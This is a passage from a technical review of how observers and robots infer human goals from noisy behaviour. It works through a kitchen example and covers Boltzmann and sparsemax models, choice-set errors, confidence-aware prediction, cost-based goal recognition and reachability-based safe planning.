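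With α = 1 and the kettle as the goal, including only "left" gives a threshold of τ = (0 − 1)/1 = −1, so "left" has probability 0 − (−1) = 1. The other moves score −2 and −4, both below τ, so they have probability zero.

| Model | Goal | Left | Right | Back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | Kettle | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | Coffee machine | 0.114 | 0.844 | 0.042 |
| Sparsemax, α = 1 | Kettle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
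| Sparsemax, α = 1 | Coffee machine | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sparsemax, α = 5 | Kettle | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0 |
| Sparsemax, α = 5 | Coffee machine | 0.267 | 0.667 | 0.067 |

If the person goes back when α = 1, both likelihoods are zero, so Bayes' rule returns 0/0 and gives no answer. In this kitchen, sparsemax at α = 1 rules out as much as the perfect-agent model does. Raising α allows more mistakes, but not equally for both goals. For any α between 4 and 6, going back is possible for someone who wants coffee and impossible for someone who wants the kettle, so an observer who sees the person go back becomes certain that they want coffee.

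Lee and colleagues designed sparsemax for imitation, where it is useful to give some actions a probability of exactly zero. When many actions are available, a Boltzmann policy can choose ones the expert would never take a noticeable share of the time. In a simulated world with four targets, their learner learned routes to all four, while a comparable learner based on the usual entropy missed some. It also outperformed the alternatives on three of four simulated control tasks and roughly matched the best of them on the fourth. The experts in these tests were computer programs, so the results do not show that sparsemax describes human mistakes well.

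Lee and colleagues also prove that their policy minimises the worst-case Brier score, which measures the squared error of predictions. In their version of the score, a confident but wrong prediction adds at most 1 point. Bayes' rule, by contrast, permanently rules out a goal if a single observed action has zero probability under it.

The usual fix is to give every action a small floor probability, which produces the mixture formula again with sparsemax in place of the Boltzmann model. With α = 1 and η = 0.05, "back" has a probability of 0.017 under both goals instead of zero, so the observer in effect ignores it and belief in the coffee machine stays at 50%. At α = 5, the same floor lowers belief in the coffee machine from 100% to 83%.

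*De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses such a probability floor when working out from AI agents' logs which steps of a computing task must come before others. Without the floor, a step logged before the prerequisites set by a proposed order would have zero probability under that order. Logging delays can make steps appear out of order, so a single misplaced entry could then rule out the correct order.

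A zero probability can be a useful warning, however. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, argue that a robot that sees a person do something it considered impossible has found an error in its model and should fall back on some safe behaviour. If every action has a minimum probability above zero, the calculation continues and the observer misses the warning unless it checks for it separately.

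### Changing what the person could have done

The actions in the denominator of the Boltzmann formula are known as the choice set. Removing an alternative makes the observed action more probable under every goal, but most of all under goals for which that alternative was a good one. After the person goes back, the observer's conclusion at β = 1 depends heavily on what else it thinks they could have done:

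| Assumed choice set | Belief in coffee machine |
|---|---|
| Left, right, back | 73% |
| Left, back | 94% |
| Right, back | 28% |
| Back only | 50% |

For example, if something blocks the way left, a person who wants the kettle loses 2 points by going back instead of right, while a person who wants coffee loses 3. Going back is then evidence that the person wants the kettle rather than coffee.

Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, apply this idea to people who use a joystick to teach an assistive robot arm. Someone who wants the arm to carry a cup of coffee upright may be unable to keep the cup from tilting. A robot that assumes the person could have demonstrated any movement will conclude that they wanted to spill the coffee. Jonnavittula and Losey recommend that the robot err towards underestimating what people can do. They prove that, when the person is perfectly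 rational, a robot that overestimates the set of movements the person could have made can become certain of the wrong reward, while one that underestimates it will at worst learn nothing.

The robot can't simply wait for people to reveal their limits, because people try to show their best attempts. Suppose a user can either tilt the cup or turn it right over, and strongly prefers tilting it (β = 5, with rewards scaled from 0 to 1). The chance of seeing the cup turned over even once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%. Jonnavittula and Losey therefore generate the alternatives from the demonstrations themselves, in three ways:

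- adding small random changes to the movement;
- finding a similar movement that needs fewer joystick inputs;
- finding a similar movement with steadier inputs.

Most of these alternatives would have spilled more coffee than the user did, so the robot infers that the user was trying to keep the cup upright.

The simulated users had various handicaps, such as slow reactions or being able to steer only one of three cars at a time. Robots that assumed the users could do anything were overconfident, while the new method was cautious and gave more weight to the true reward. Ten students then taught a real robot arm three tasks, giving three to five demonstrations of each. The new method estimated their objectives more accurately than standard Bayesian IRL or a version that used only random changes, and the students rated it higher (p < 0.01). However, the experimenters had made it impossible to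 demonstrate any of the three tasks properly, so the study tested only the situation the method was built for.

Freedman and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite, that robots should err towards a large choice set. They drew random choice sets for a simulated person and a robot in grid worlds containing lava. When the best route was in both choice sets, a robot whose choice set was too small tended to be overconfident, and one whose choice set was too large tended to be underconfident. Jonnavittula and Losey prove the reverse, but they assume a perfectly rational person and a robot that knows this. The rationality assumption matters, because in the kitchen example with β = 1, dropping "right" from the choice set makes the observer more confident.

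The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because the harm depends on which alternatives the robot gets wrong. Freedman and colleagues found by far the worst results when the robot's choice set included a best route that the person did not have and left out some routes the person did have. The person's choice could then be the worst in the robot's set, and the robot would learn the opposite of what they wanted. Jonnavittula and Losey's method reduces this risk by adding alternatives that are mostly worse than the demonstration. Freedman and colleagues' one realistic example also supports this approach. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and a robot that wrongly assumed they had also considered one lava-free route ending elsewhere learned a badly wrong reward.

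### Learning when everyone falls short

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, keep flawed behaviour in the data without modelling how people make mistakes. Their method requires a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible behaviour. It keeps every reward function under which all demonstrators stay within their limits. Adding demonstrators can shrink this feasible reward set but never enlarge it.

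In the earlier record of 100 kitchen visits, the person stepped left 87 times, right 11 times and back twice. The average loss is 0.30 points per visit if they want the kettle and 1.80 if they want coffee, so a limit of 0.5 rules out coffee and keeps the kettle. Each step back adds only 0.04 to the kettle's average, so an occasional odd action matters little. If the only record is a single visit in which the person stepped back, the loss is 4 points for the kettle and 3 for coffee, and the limit rules out both. The designer can then infer that the limit is too strict or that a goal is missing.

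Kim and colleagues prove that the method can come close to the correct set of reward functions in two situations. The first is when the demonstrators, or some blend of them, behave almost optimally. The second is when the demonstrators differ enough that every seriously wrong reward function would put at least one of them over the limit, even if none of them is good.

They tested both in a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcut portals. The score measured how far truly optimal behaviour fell short under the learned reward, so lower was better. When each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, the score fell from 0.428 with one demonstrator to 0.002 with 20, while maximum entropy IRL's fell from 0.594 to 0.330. When each demonstrator knew only one portal, the score fell from 0.389 to 0.043, while maximum entropy IRL's barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550. Maximum entropy IRL gives high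 rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, and here most of them ignored most of the portals.

A test with a small language model gave a similar result. Five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools and called the other four incorrectly. The learned reward scored a fully correct answer above a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for maximum entropy IRL, which was worse than guessing.

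The method depends on limits that someone has to supply. A limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward function, and one that is too loose excludes very little. When nobody knows how far the demonstrators fall short, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with a loose limit and gradually tightening it while checking the results on separate data.

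## How does an observer lose confidence when behaviour does not fit?

An observer with a fixed β can respond to a step back only by moving its belief between the kettle and the coffee machine. If the observer is also unsure of β, it can explain the step by a low β, meaning that the person's movements have little to do with either goal. A low β makes going back fairly likely whatever the person wants, so the observer mostly lowers its estimate of β and stays almost as uncertain about the goal as before.

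### Inferring β and the goal together

Suppose the observer thinks β is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 3, and gives the kettle and the coffee machine even odds as usual. There are six combinations of a goal and a β, each with a prior of 1/6. When the person goes back, the observer applies Bayes' rule to all six. Adding the two goals together for each β gives the observer's new belief about β:

| β | Belief before | Back, if kettle | Back, if coffee | Belief after |
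|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.333 | 0.333 | 92% |
| 1 | 33% | 0.016 | 0.042 | 8% |
| 3 | 33% | 0.000006 | 0.00012 | 0.02% |

Belief in β = 0 rises to 92% because someone who moves at random goes back a third of the time, while someone with a β of 1 or 3 hardly ever does. The observer's belief that the coffee machine is the goal is now 52%, the average of what it would have concluded at each β (50%, 73% and 95%), weighted by the last column.

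The observer still learns from ordinary behaviour. If the person goes left instead, the observer's belief that the kettle is the goal rises to 83%, compared with 88% when β is fixed at 1, and the belief that β = 0 falls to 25%.

The step back changes the observer's predictions far more than its beliefs about the goals. After seeing it, the observer would expect the following on the next visit:

| Observer | Left | Right | Back |
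|---|---|---|---|
| β fixed at 3 | 5% | 95% | 0.01% |
| β inferred | 33% | 36% | 31% |

A robot that planned its movements using the first row would keep clear of the coffee machine and might stop right behind the person. If it used the second row, it would leave room on all sides.

The mixture model treated each action separately, so it did not pick up the pattern when the person went back on five mornings in a row. An observer that infers β accumulates evidence from one morning to the next, and after the fifth it assigns a probability of 99.998% to β = 0.

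Random movement (β = 0) is still the wrong explanation if the person keeps going back because their glasses are in the hall. An observer who settles on it gives only a 0.4% chance to the person doing the same thing for another five mornings. The observer can tell from the fall in β that neither goal fits, but not what the person's actual goal is.

The method also depends on which values of β the observer allows. If the observer considered only 1 and 3, it would settle on β = 1 after the step back and again be 73% sure that the person wants the coffee machine. Like the filter that deletes unlikely moves, the method misses a mistake that looks like progress towards another goal. If someone who wants the kettle steps right by accident, the observer's belief that they want the coffee machine rises to 83%, and β = 0 becomes less likely.

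### Model confidence in a flying robot

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, used this idea to steer a small quadcopter across a room where a person was walking. No model of a person is perfect. In a follow-up paper, *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance*, Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues explain that if a robot's model gives too little probability to what the person then does, the robot may plan a path that looks safe but isn't.

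Fisac and colleagues call β "model confidence" and argue that it need not describe the person's rationality. It is high when the person's movements have fit the robot's model well and low when they have not, whatever the reason. For example, someone who walks around spilt coffee is behaving sensibly, but the detour will fit poorly if the robot's model doesn't include the spill.

Their robot assumes that people prefer short routes. The Q-value of a step is the negative of the total distance travelled if the person takes that step and then goes straight to the goal. A one-metre step directly away from the goal therefore adds two metres to the journey. With distances in metres, such a step is about 10% less likely than a one-metre step towards the goal at β = 0.05, and about 485 million times less likely at β = 10.

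Each time the robot measures the person's position, it works out which way they moved and uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about β. The update must be very fast, so the robot considers only about ten values of β, spaced on a logarithmic scale. Fisac and colleagues found that even this small set clearly improved on a fixed value.

With Bayes' rule alone, confidence would recover slowly. Suppose the kitchen observer knows that the person wants the kettle, starts with equal belief in β = 0, 1 and 3, and sees one step back. Belief in β = 3 falls to 0.002%. If the person goes left on every later visit, the observer takes 56 visits to consider β = 3 more likely than β = 1.

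Fisac and colleagues avoid this by assuming β can change over time. Between measurements, the robot shifts its belief slightly towards equal weight on every value of β, so older observations count for less. If the kitchen observer moved a tenth of the way towards equal weights after each visit, β = 3 would become more probable than β = 1 on the fifth visit instead of the 56th.

This smoothing also lets confidence fall quickly after a long spell of predictable behaviour. Suppose the person goes left 20 times and then goes back. Without smoothing, the observer then gives β = 0 a probability of about one in ten million and settles on β = 1. With smoothing, it gives β = 0 a probability of 83%.

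When the person could be heading to one of several places, the robot keeps a probability for each pairing of a goal and a value of β, as the kitchen observer did with its six combinations. If the person walks directly to a known goal, the robot becomes sure of both the goal and its model of the person. If the person paces while on the phone or looks for something they have lost, no known goal explains the movement, and the robot's estimate of β falls.

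When the model has many adjustable parts, tracking every pairing is impractical, so the robot can keep a single running estimate of those parts and update only its belief about β. For example, the quadcopter estimated the person's walking speed from a running average. Fisac and colleagues suggest that a robot could also use a falling β to decide when to take the time to refit its model. Researchers have since applied model confidence to robots that learn from people's physical corrections.

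### From confidence to a flight path

The robot uses its belief about β to predict where the person will be. It starts from their current position and calculates the probability of each possible next step, then repeats this for later steps. The likely positions form a narrow band leading to the goal when β is high and spread widely around the person when β is low.

The planner then looks for an efficient path that avoids the person's likely positions. It counts a collision if the quadcopter enters a 30-centimetre square centred on the person, at any height. Wind and motor limits can cause a real quadcopter to stray from its planned path, so the planner enlarges this area by the largest deviation that the flight controller allows. It rejects any point on a path that, according to the forecast, has more than a 1% chance of falling inside the enlarged area.

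This check can underestimate the risk of a collision. The designer would like to limit the chance of a collision at any time during the flight, but that is slow to calculate because the person's position at each moment depends on their position just before. Fisac and colleagues instead use the highest risk at any single moment. The risk for the whole flight can't be lower than this figure and may be much higher. For example, a path with a 0.8% risk at each of ten moments would pass the check, although the total risk could be as high as 8%.

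Fisac and colleagues accept this because the robot keeps replanning and can change course if the risk grows. Their guarantee also depends on how well the model predicts the person's movements, although the limit on the quadcopter's deviation holds even in the worst case.

### What happened with real walkers

To test the method, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walking paths from 16 people in three settings. They replayed each recording while a simulated quadcopter flew to its destination. The quadcopter used either an inferred β or a β fixed at 0.05 or 10. They measured how close it came to the person and how long it took to arrive.

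| Setting | Distance from the person | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| The robot knew the goal and there were no obstacles | Similar for all three | Similar for all three |
| The person walked around a coffee spill unknown to the robot | Inferred β kept farther away than either fixed value | Inferred β was faster than either fixed value |
| The person visited two known goals, then an unknown one | Similar for all three | Inferred β was several seconds faster than either fixed value |

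When the model was complete, inferring β neither helped nor hurt. The robot's confidence in its model started low but soon rose as the person walked straight to the goal. Inferring β helped most clearly in the coffee spill case. With β fixed at 10, the robot did not change course and came dangerously close to the person. Fixing β at 0.05 led to large detours, yet the robot still came closer to people than the one that inferred β. In the unknown goal case, which most resembles the glasses in the hall, inferring β saved time but did not make the flight measurably safer.

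Inferring β worked better than the two fixed values, which are close to total distrust and total trust, but a moderate fixed value might have done nearly as well. The people in the recordings also could not react to the quadcopter, which matches the model's assumption that people ignore the robot. In a real room, they might step out of its way or stop to look at it. Fisac and colleagues did fly a real quadcopter around a person, but only as a demonstration.

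### Comparing the costs of plans

Fisac and colleagues' method needs a Q-value for every action. Researchers in automated planning, who call goal inference "goal recognition", often compare the costs of whole plans instead. A program called a planner finds the lowest-cost sequence of actions that reaches a goal. The observer can then calculate how much the person's behaviour has added to the cost of reaching each goal.

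Ramírez and Geffner's first version of this idea, in 2009, accepted a goal only if the observed actions belonged to one of the cheapest plans for it. Like the perfect-agent model, it could rule out every goal after a single detour. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced this test with a probability. For each goal G and observed actions O, they run the planner twice and take the difference:

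Δ = cost of the cheapest plan for G that includes O − cost of the cheapest plan for G that does not

They assume that a person pursuing G prefers cheaper plans in the Boltzmann manner, so the odds of seeing O rather than something else are exp(−βΔ). Turning these odds into a probability gives

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ))

In the kitchen, a trip to the kettle loses 4 points if it includes a step back and none if it does not, so Δ is 4. For the coffee machine, Δ is 3. At β = 1, the likelihood of a step back is 0.018 for the kettle and 0.047 for the coffee machine, so belief in the coffee machine rises to 73%. A step left has a Δ of −2 for the kettle and 2 for the coffee machine, and raises belief in the kettle to 88%. Both beliefs match those under the Boltzmann model to the nearest percentage point.

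The two methods agree less well when there are many good plans. Ramírez and Geffner count only the best plan that includes the observed actions and the best plan that does not, to avoid adding up the probabilities of every plan. If a goal has four equally good plans and only one includes the observed actions, their formula gives those actions a probability of a half, when a quarter would be more accurate. They consider the approximation reasonable when better plans are much more likely than worse ones and the best plan of each kind is clearly better than the rest.

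The main illustration is a walk across an 11-by-11 grid with six possible destinations. The walker reaches destination E, but by such an indirect route that the 2009 method would have excluded all six. After six steps, the detour has added 3.2 to the cost of reaching destination A and only 0.8 to the cost of reaching C. At β = 1, that makes the observed steps about 7.5 times as likely for a walker going to C as for one going to A. The new method favours A, B and C early in the walk, then C and D, and finally E.

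Ramírez and Geffner also tested the method on simulated plans from six areas, including household cooking and computer intrusion. In the two areas where the plans were deliberately inefficient, the true goal was always among the most likely once the observer had seen half the actions. But these areas had only two or three possible goals.

### When worse behaviour produces more confidence

Some behaviour is inefficient whatever the goal. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, imagine watching a cook who might be making fried eggs, boiled potatoes or chicken soup. Peeling potatoes makes sense for only one of these dishes, and heating the oven doesn't help with any of them. They argue that an observer should become less sure of the goal as it sees more behaviour like heating the oven, until it considers all the goals about equally likely.

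Ramírez and Geffner's formula can instead make the observer more confident. Masters and Sardina prove that if a detour adds the same cost to every goal, the leading goal becomes more probable. When Δ is small for the leading goal, the 1 in the formula's denominator makes up a large part of the total and lowers that goal's score. As the detour grows, exp(βΔ) becomes so large for every goal that the 1 hardly matters, so the leading goal's probability rises relative to the others.

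They found a different problem in a formula by Vered, Kaminka and Biham. The formula scores each goal by dividing the cost of the cheapest plan for reaching it by the cost of the cheapest plan that also includes the observed behaviour. A long detour adds the same large amount to the denominator for every goal, so the scores depend mainly on the numerator. The most distant goal then gets the highest score because it has the largest numerator, even if the agent is nowhere near it.

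However, Masters and Sardina saw that the best of these scores could serve another purpose. Their rationality measure is

RM = the largest value, over all goals, of (cheapest cost to the goal) / (cheapest cost to the goal via the observed path)

RM is 1 if the behaviour is efficient for at least one goal, and it falls towards 0 as the behaviour becomes wasteful for all of them. It gives the agent the benefit of the doubt by judging the path against the goal that explains it best. Their self-modulating formula uses RM to set β, and also drops the troublesome 1:

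P(G | O) ∝ exp(−βΔ), with β = RM^γ

The designer chooses γ, a positive number that controls how quickly confidence falls.

In one of their examples, an agent in a grid has three possible goals. It takes an efficient route towards goal 1 as far as a point v, then walks in loops that keep returning to v. When it first reaches v, its path has added nothing to the cost of reaching goal 1, but about 4.1 to the cost of goal 2 and 8.8 to the cost of goal 3. RM is 1, so β is 1. The scores are 1, exp(−4.1) and exp(−8.8), so goal 1 has a probability of 98%.

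After one loop, the whole journey to goal 1 will cost about two and a half times as much as the direct route. RM falls to 0.41 and, with γ = 2, β falls to 0.165. The loop adds the same cost to every goal, so the gaps of 4.1 and 8.8 don't change, but the lower β gives them much less weight. The scores are in the ratio 1 to 0.51 to 0.23, which gives goal 1 a probability of 58%. For comparison, the table includes Ramírez and Geffner's formula with β fixed at 0.1.

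| Visit to v | Goal 1, Ramírez and Geffner | RM | β | Goal 1, self-modulating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 42.0% | 1 | 1 | 98.4% |
| 2nd | 46.6% | 0.41 | 0.165 | 57.5% |
| 3rd | 47.9% | 0.25 | 0.065 | 43.0% |
| 10th | 48.2% | 0.07 | 0.005 | 33.8% |

By the tenth visit, the self-modulating formula gives the three goals almost equal probabilities, while the older formula produces a more confident prediction than it did when the agent was walking efficiently.

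The difference is larger when the agent zigzags. In another example, Ramírez and Geffner's formula with β = 1 gives goal 3 a probability of 98%, then a few steps later gives goal 1 more than 99%. The self-modulating formula also switches between the two goals, but with probabilities of 63% and 60%. It always ranks the goals in the same order as the older formula, and only the gaps between their probabilities change. A system that acts only when a goal reaches, for example, 90% would therefore be less likely to act on a goal that looks likely only briefly.

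*Expecting the unexpected*, a later journal version of this work, notes that the anomalies arise even when an agent is only slightly inefficient, but may be noticeable only when it is highly erratic. In the kitchen example, if a wet floor made going back 10 points worse for either goal, Ramírez and Geffner's formula would raise belief in the coffee machine only slightly, from 72.5% to 73.1%.

### Confidence that cannot recover

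Once RM has fallen, it can't rise again during the same journey, because the observed path includes every detour and nothing the agent does later can reduce that path's cost. An agent that wanders for a minute and then walks purposefully to its goal keeps its low β to the end. The observer can still become surer of the goal as the gaps between the costs grow, but more slowly than it should. Masters and Sardina leave restoring confidence to future work. Fisac and colleagues' smoothing is one solution, since it gradually reduces the influence of old observations.

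RM also depends on the length of the journey. Suppose the shortest trip to either appliance takes 4 points. A step back then gives an RM of 4/7, or 0.57, and with γ = 2 the observer's belief in the coffee machine is 58%. If the shortest trip takes 40 points, the same step back gives an RM of 40/43, or 0.93, and belief in the coffee machine is 70%. It may be reasonable to forgive a small detour on a long trip, but the designer has to decide where each journey starts. An observer that infers β from individual actions does not have this problem.

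The observer may not need the whole path to rank the goals. In *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains* (2019), Masters and Sardina consider a traveller who criss-crosses an airport to buy a newspaper, use the toilet and get coffee before going to a boarding gate. The cost of the path so far is the same whichever gate the traveller wants, so it drops out of the comparison. The ranking then depends only on the cost from the current position to each gate minus the cost from the entrance to that gate. Someone who saw the traveller only once could therefore rank the gates in the same order as someone who had followed them the whole way. But only the second observer would know how erratic the traveller had been, and so how far to trust the ranking.

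Masters and Sardina support the self-modulating formula with proofs and constructed paths rather than records of real behaviour. They show that its confidence falls when it should. There is no evidence yet that its probabilities are accurate, for example that a goal given a probability of 58% is the right one 58% of the time.

### Learning what odd behaviour looks like

Lowering β treats all behaviour the model can't explain as random, but often it isn't. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) gives the example of an agent that takes the best route according to its private costs, which looks inefficient to an observer who doesn't know them. An observer who could learn such regularities would not have to lose as much confidence.

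Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026), in *GRAIL*, describe a person who can walk to the grocery shop by two equally quick routes, east then north or north then east. The person always goes north first to pass through a park. Their workplace is to the south-east. If the person sets off east, an observer that looks only at efficiency considers the shop and the workplace equally likely. Someone who knew the person's habits would guess the workplace.

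Elhadad and colleagues' method learns these habits from earlier trips. It trains a separate model for each possible goal to imitate how people with that goal behave. It then compares a new, unfinished path with what each model would have done and picks the goal whose model has the smallest average error. If the kitchen observer had often seen this person fetch their glasses before making tea, it would learn to expect a step back from someone who wants the kettle.

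An experiment in a small grid world compared three versions of the method, each using a different imitation technique, with a standard method that learns Q-values for each goal. Results were scored by F1, a measure of accuracy for which 1 is perfect. When simulated agents had a fixed preference between equally short routes, all three versions scored 1 after observing 20% to 40% of the path. The standard method scored between 0.3 and 0.5, no better than guessing between the two goals.

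In another test, the agents made pointless turns before every move. With six possible goals and 30% of the path visible, the simplest version, which copies the recorded actions directly, scored 0.84, compared with 0.57 for the standard method. With two goals and 10% of the path visible, the standard method scored slightly higher, at 0.83 compared with 0.80. The standard method also did better in some tests with efficient agents, particularly with few goals and little of the path visible. Learning from behaviour therefore helps most when the behaviour consistently departs from the efficient route.

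The method needs examples of each goal, though seven per goal were enough in the grid world. All the odd behaviour was simulated using rules that Elhadad and colleagues wrote. The method also has no equivalent of a falling β. It always picks one of the known goals, even if the path fits all of them badly, and its scores are not calibrated probabilities. Elhadad and colleagues list unknown goals and better estimates of uncertainty as future work. An observer could combine the two approaches by using learned habits to explain familiar behaviour and lowering β when it sees something new.

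A more specific model of human limits can also replace some of the noise. In *More than Irrational* (2026), Zhu, Katt and Kaski infer how quickly a simulated navigator forgets from fewer than 100 steps of its behaviour. With such a model, someone who turns back because they have forgotten where a door is would look forgetful rather than random.

### How people recognise goals

An experiment by Berkovitz and Parush suggests that human observers do not always find efficient movement the easiest to interpret, contrary to the assumption behind planning-based methods. Thirty people watched a robot arm move towards one of two equally distant objects and pressed a key as soon as they thought they knew which one it would reach. Each person saw the same 14 paths, which ranged from straight lines to wide curves, in random order.

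People tended to answer fastest when the arm stayed as far as possible from the object it was not reaching for. That path was straight for one target, but for the other it was the most curved path in the experiment, and so the least efficient. People were slowest when the path began like a path to the other object.

Treger and Kaminka (2022), in *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition*, recreated the 14 paths in a simulation to test whether existing algorithms would be uncertain in the same places as people. They defined an algorithm's decision time as the point when the probability of the correct object rose above 50% and stayed there. The formulas of Ramírez and Geffner, Vered and colleagues, and Masters and Sardina gave identical decision times, which accounted for 39% of the variation in people's response times. This modest link came from only one of the two objects.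 For the other, the algorithms decided early on every path, while people's response times varied.

Treger and Kaminka suspected that people had learned during the experiment what kinds of curves to expect, so they built an algorithm that stores known paths and assumes that the arm will join the nearest one and then head efficiently for the object. With all 14 paths stored, its decision times accounted for 69% of the variation. When they removed the path being tested, the figure rose to 80%, so the result did not depend on an exact match.

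This supports Elhadad and colleagues' view that an observer should learn how people actually move. A straight path can be ambiguous if the observer has seen curved paths to the other object start the same way, and a very inefficient path can be clear if no similar path has led anywhere else. But the comparison used 14 paths in one simple task, and Treger and Kaminka describe their algorithm as preliminary.

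The experiment cannot show whether people lose confidence in the way Masters and Sardina propose. With only two goals, the correct one passes 50% as soon as it becomes more likely than the other. The self-modulating formula never changes which goal is more likely, so it was bound to give the same decision times as Ramírez and Geffner's. In a better test, people would report how sure they were as the arm moved, and some paths would lead to neither object. Treger and Kaminka mention an earlier study in which people saw something move directly towards a place they had not considered. They inferred a new goal instead of becoming less sure of the ones they already had in mind.

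## Which human actions can a robot safely leave out of its predictions?

A robot crossing the kitchen needs to predict where the person will be over the next few seconds. The most cautious prediction includes every position the person could physically reach, which engineers call the full forward reachable set. For someone who can walk in any direction, this set is a disc that grows over time. A robot that stays outside the disc won't hit the person, but it may have no useful route left.

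The other option is to calculate a probability for each position the person might move to and avoid only the more likely ones, as Fisac and colleagues' quadcopter did. This leaves the robot more room to move, but it is unsafe when the model of the person is wrong. Inferring β helps only after the person has begun to do things to which the model gave a low probability.

### Sorting actions into likely and unlikely

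*A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) proposes a method between these two. The robot uses its model of the person only to sort actions into likely and unlikely. It assumes that actions with a probability below a threshold, δ, will not happen, and treats all the others as equally possible.

An action's probability is its average over the goals, weighted by the robot's current belief in each:

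P(a | belief) = Σ P(a | s,goal) × P(goal)

In the kitchen, at β = 1 and even odds, this gives probabilities of 0.491 for "left", 0.481 for "right" and 0.029 for "back". With δ = 0.05, the robot drops "back" and may plan a path close behind the person. Lowering δ to 0.02 keeps "back", so the robot must leave as much room behind the person as on either side, even though a step left is 17 times as likely as a step back.

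If δ is 0, the prediction is the full forward reachable set. If δ is 0.5, the robot drops all three moves and predicts nothing. The right value also depends on how finely the designer divides the actions. With 100 equally likely headings, each would have a probability of 0.01, and δ = 0.02 would exclude them all. Bansal and colleagues model walkers who can take any heading, so they apply δ to the probability density instead.

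Neither the threshold nor the quadcopter's 1% limit on collision risk caps the risk over a whole journey. Someone who takes ten steps in the kitchen has about a one in four chance of going back at least once.

### Tracking position and belief together

The robot has to work out the likely actions again for each step it predicts. Bajcsy (2022), in *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, explains that reusing the first step's likely actions would mean assuming the person picks a new goal at random before each step. Someone who has just stepped left probably wants the kettle, so the prediction for the second step should reflect that.

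Bansal and colleagues therefore predict a joint state, z, which combines the person's position with the belief the robot would hold by then. The set of allowed actions depends on both:

U(z) = {u : P(u | z) ≥ δ}

Here u is a human action. In the kitchen, with δ = 0.02, the first step determines whether the robot allows a step back next:

| First step | Belief in kettle | Probability of "back" next | Allowed? |
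|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 0.029 | Yes |
| Left | 88% | 0.019 | No |
| Right | 12% | 0.039 | Yes |
| Back | 27% | 0.035 | Yes |

The prediction leaves out only one of the nine possible two-step paths, a step left followed by a step back. With δ = 0.05, it would keep only the four paths made up entirely of left and right steps.

The eight paths at δ = 0.02 include going back twice, which has a probability of about one in 1,000. The method applies the threshold to each step separately, so a series of fairly unlikely steps can stay in the prediction even when the whole path is very unlikely. This makes the method more cautious than one that calculates the probability of each final position.

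People move continuously, so a robot can't list every path they might take. Bansal and colleagues instead use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a technique from control theory for finding every state that a moving system can get to. Here, each state combines the person's position with the robot's belief. The calculation starts with a small set of states around the current position and belief, then expands it as fast as the allowed actions can change them. After three seconds, the set covers every combination of position and belief that the person could have produced by then.

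To calculate the patch, the computer gives each joint state a value V, which is zero or less inside the patch and positive outside. It then solves

∂V/∂τ + max ∇V · f(z,u) = 0

where τ is the time into the future and f(z,u) is the rate at which position and belief change if the person takes action u. At the edge of the patch, the gradient ∇V points outwards. The maximum is over the actions in U(z), so it selects the one that pushes the edge out fastest. V then falls just outside the edge, and a state joins the patch when its V reaches zero. Finally, the robot discards the beliefs and plans a path that avoids all the positions in the patch.

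The computing time grows exponentially with the number of goals, because each goal adds a dimension to the map, but it grows only linearly with how far ahead the robot looks. If people can change goals, a standard Bayesian predictor's computing time grows exponentially with how far ahead it looks, because it must consider every sequence of goals. In Bajcsy's tests with two goals, the Bayesian predictor became impractical for predictions more than 1.8 seconds ahead.

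### When the guarantee holds

The method guarantees safety only if the robot sorts the person's actions correctly. In Bansal and colleagues' condition, every action that is likely enough given the person's true goal must also be likely enough given the robot's belief:

P(u | x, true goal) ≥ δ implies P(u | z) ≥ δ

Here x is the person's position. If this condition holds, the prediction contains every position the person can reach through actions that have a probability of at least δ under their true goal. The robot's probabilities can be wrong, as long as it gives each of these actions a probability of at least δ.

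Suppose the person wants coffee and δ is 0.02. At even odds the condition holds, because all three moves pass the threshold under both the true goal and the robot's belief. If the person then steps left by mistake, the robot becomes 88% sure of the kettle. A step back now has a probability of 0.042 for this person but only 0.019 under the robot's belief, so the robot wrongly leaves it out of its predictions. Bansal and colleagues state the condition for the belief at the moment of prediction, but in this example it also has to hold for the robot's later beliefs.

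If the person takes an action the robot left out of its predictions, the guarantee no longer applies, and the robot may already be heading for where the person steps. The robot still uses the action to update its belief as usual, then makes a new prediction from the person's new position. Whether it can then avoid a collision depends on how close it is to the person and how quickly it can stop.

### A person walking between two goals

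Bansal and colleagues tested a case in which the true goal was missing from the model. The robot assumed that a person was walking to one of two places and that their heading varied around the direct route with a standard deviation of 45 degrees. The person actually walked straight to a third place midway between the two. A robot using a Bayesian predictor collided with the person, while one using the set-based method passed safely. They got the same result in tests with a person and a TurtleBot 2, a small wheeled robot.

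A heading between the two goals is fairly likely for any single step. But the Bayesian predictor models it as an error by someone walking to one of the goals, and in that model such errors tend to cancel out over several steps. It therefore gives little probability to positions straight ahead. The set-based method checks each step separately, so it keeps the middle path even with δ as high as 0.2.

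Bajcsy also reports that the TurtleBot had to leave the test area to avoid the full forward reachable set, which is every position the person could reach.

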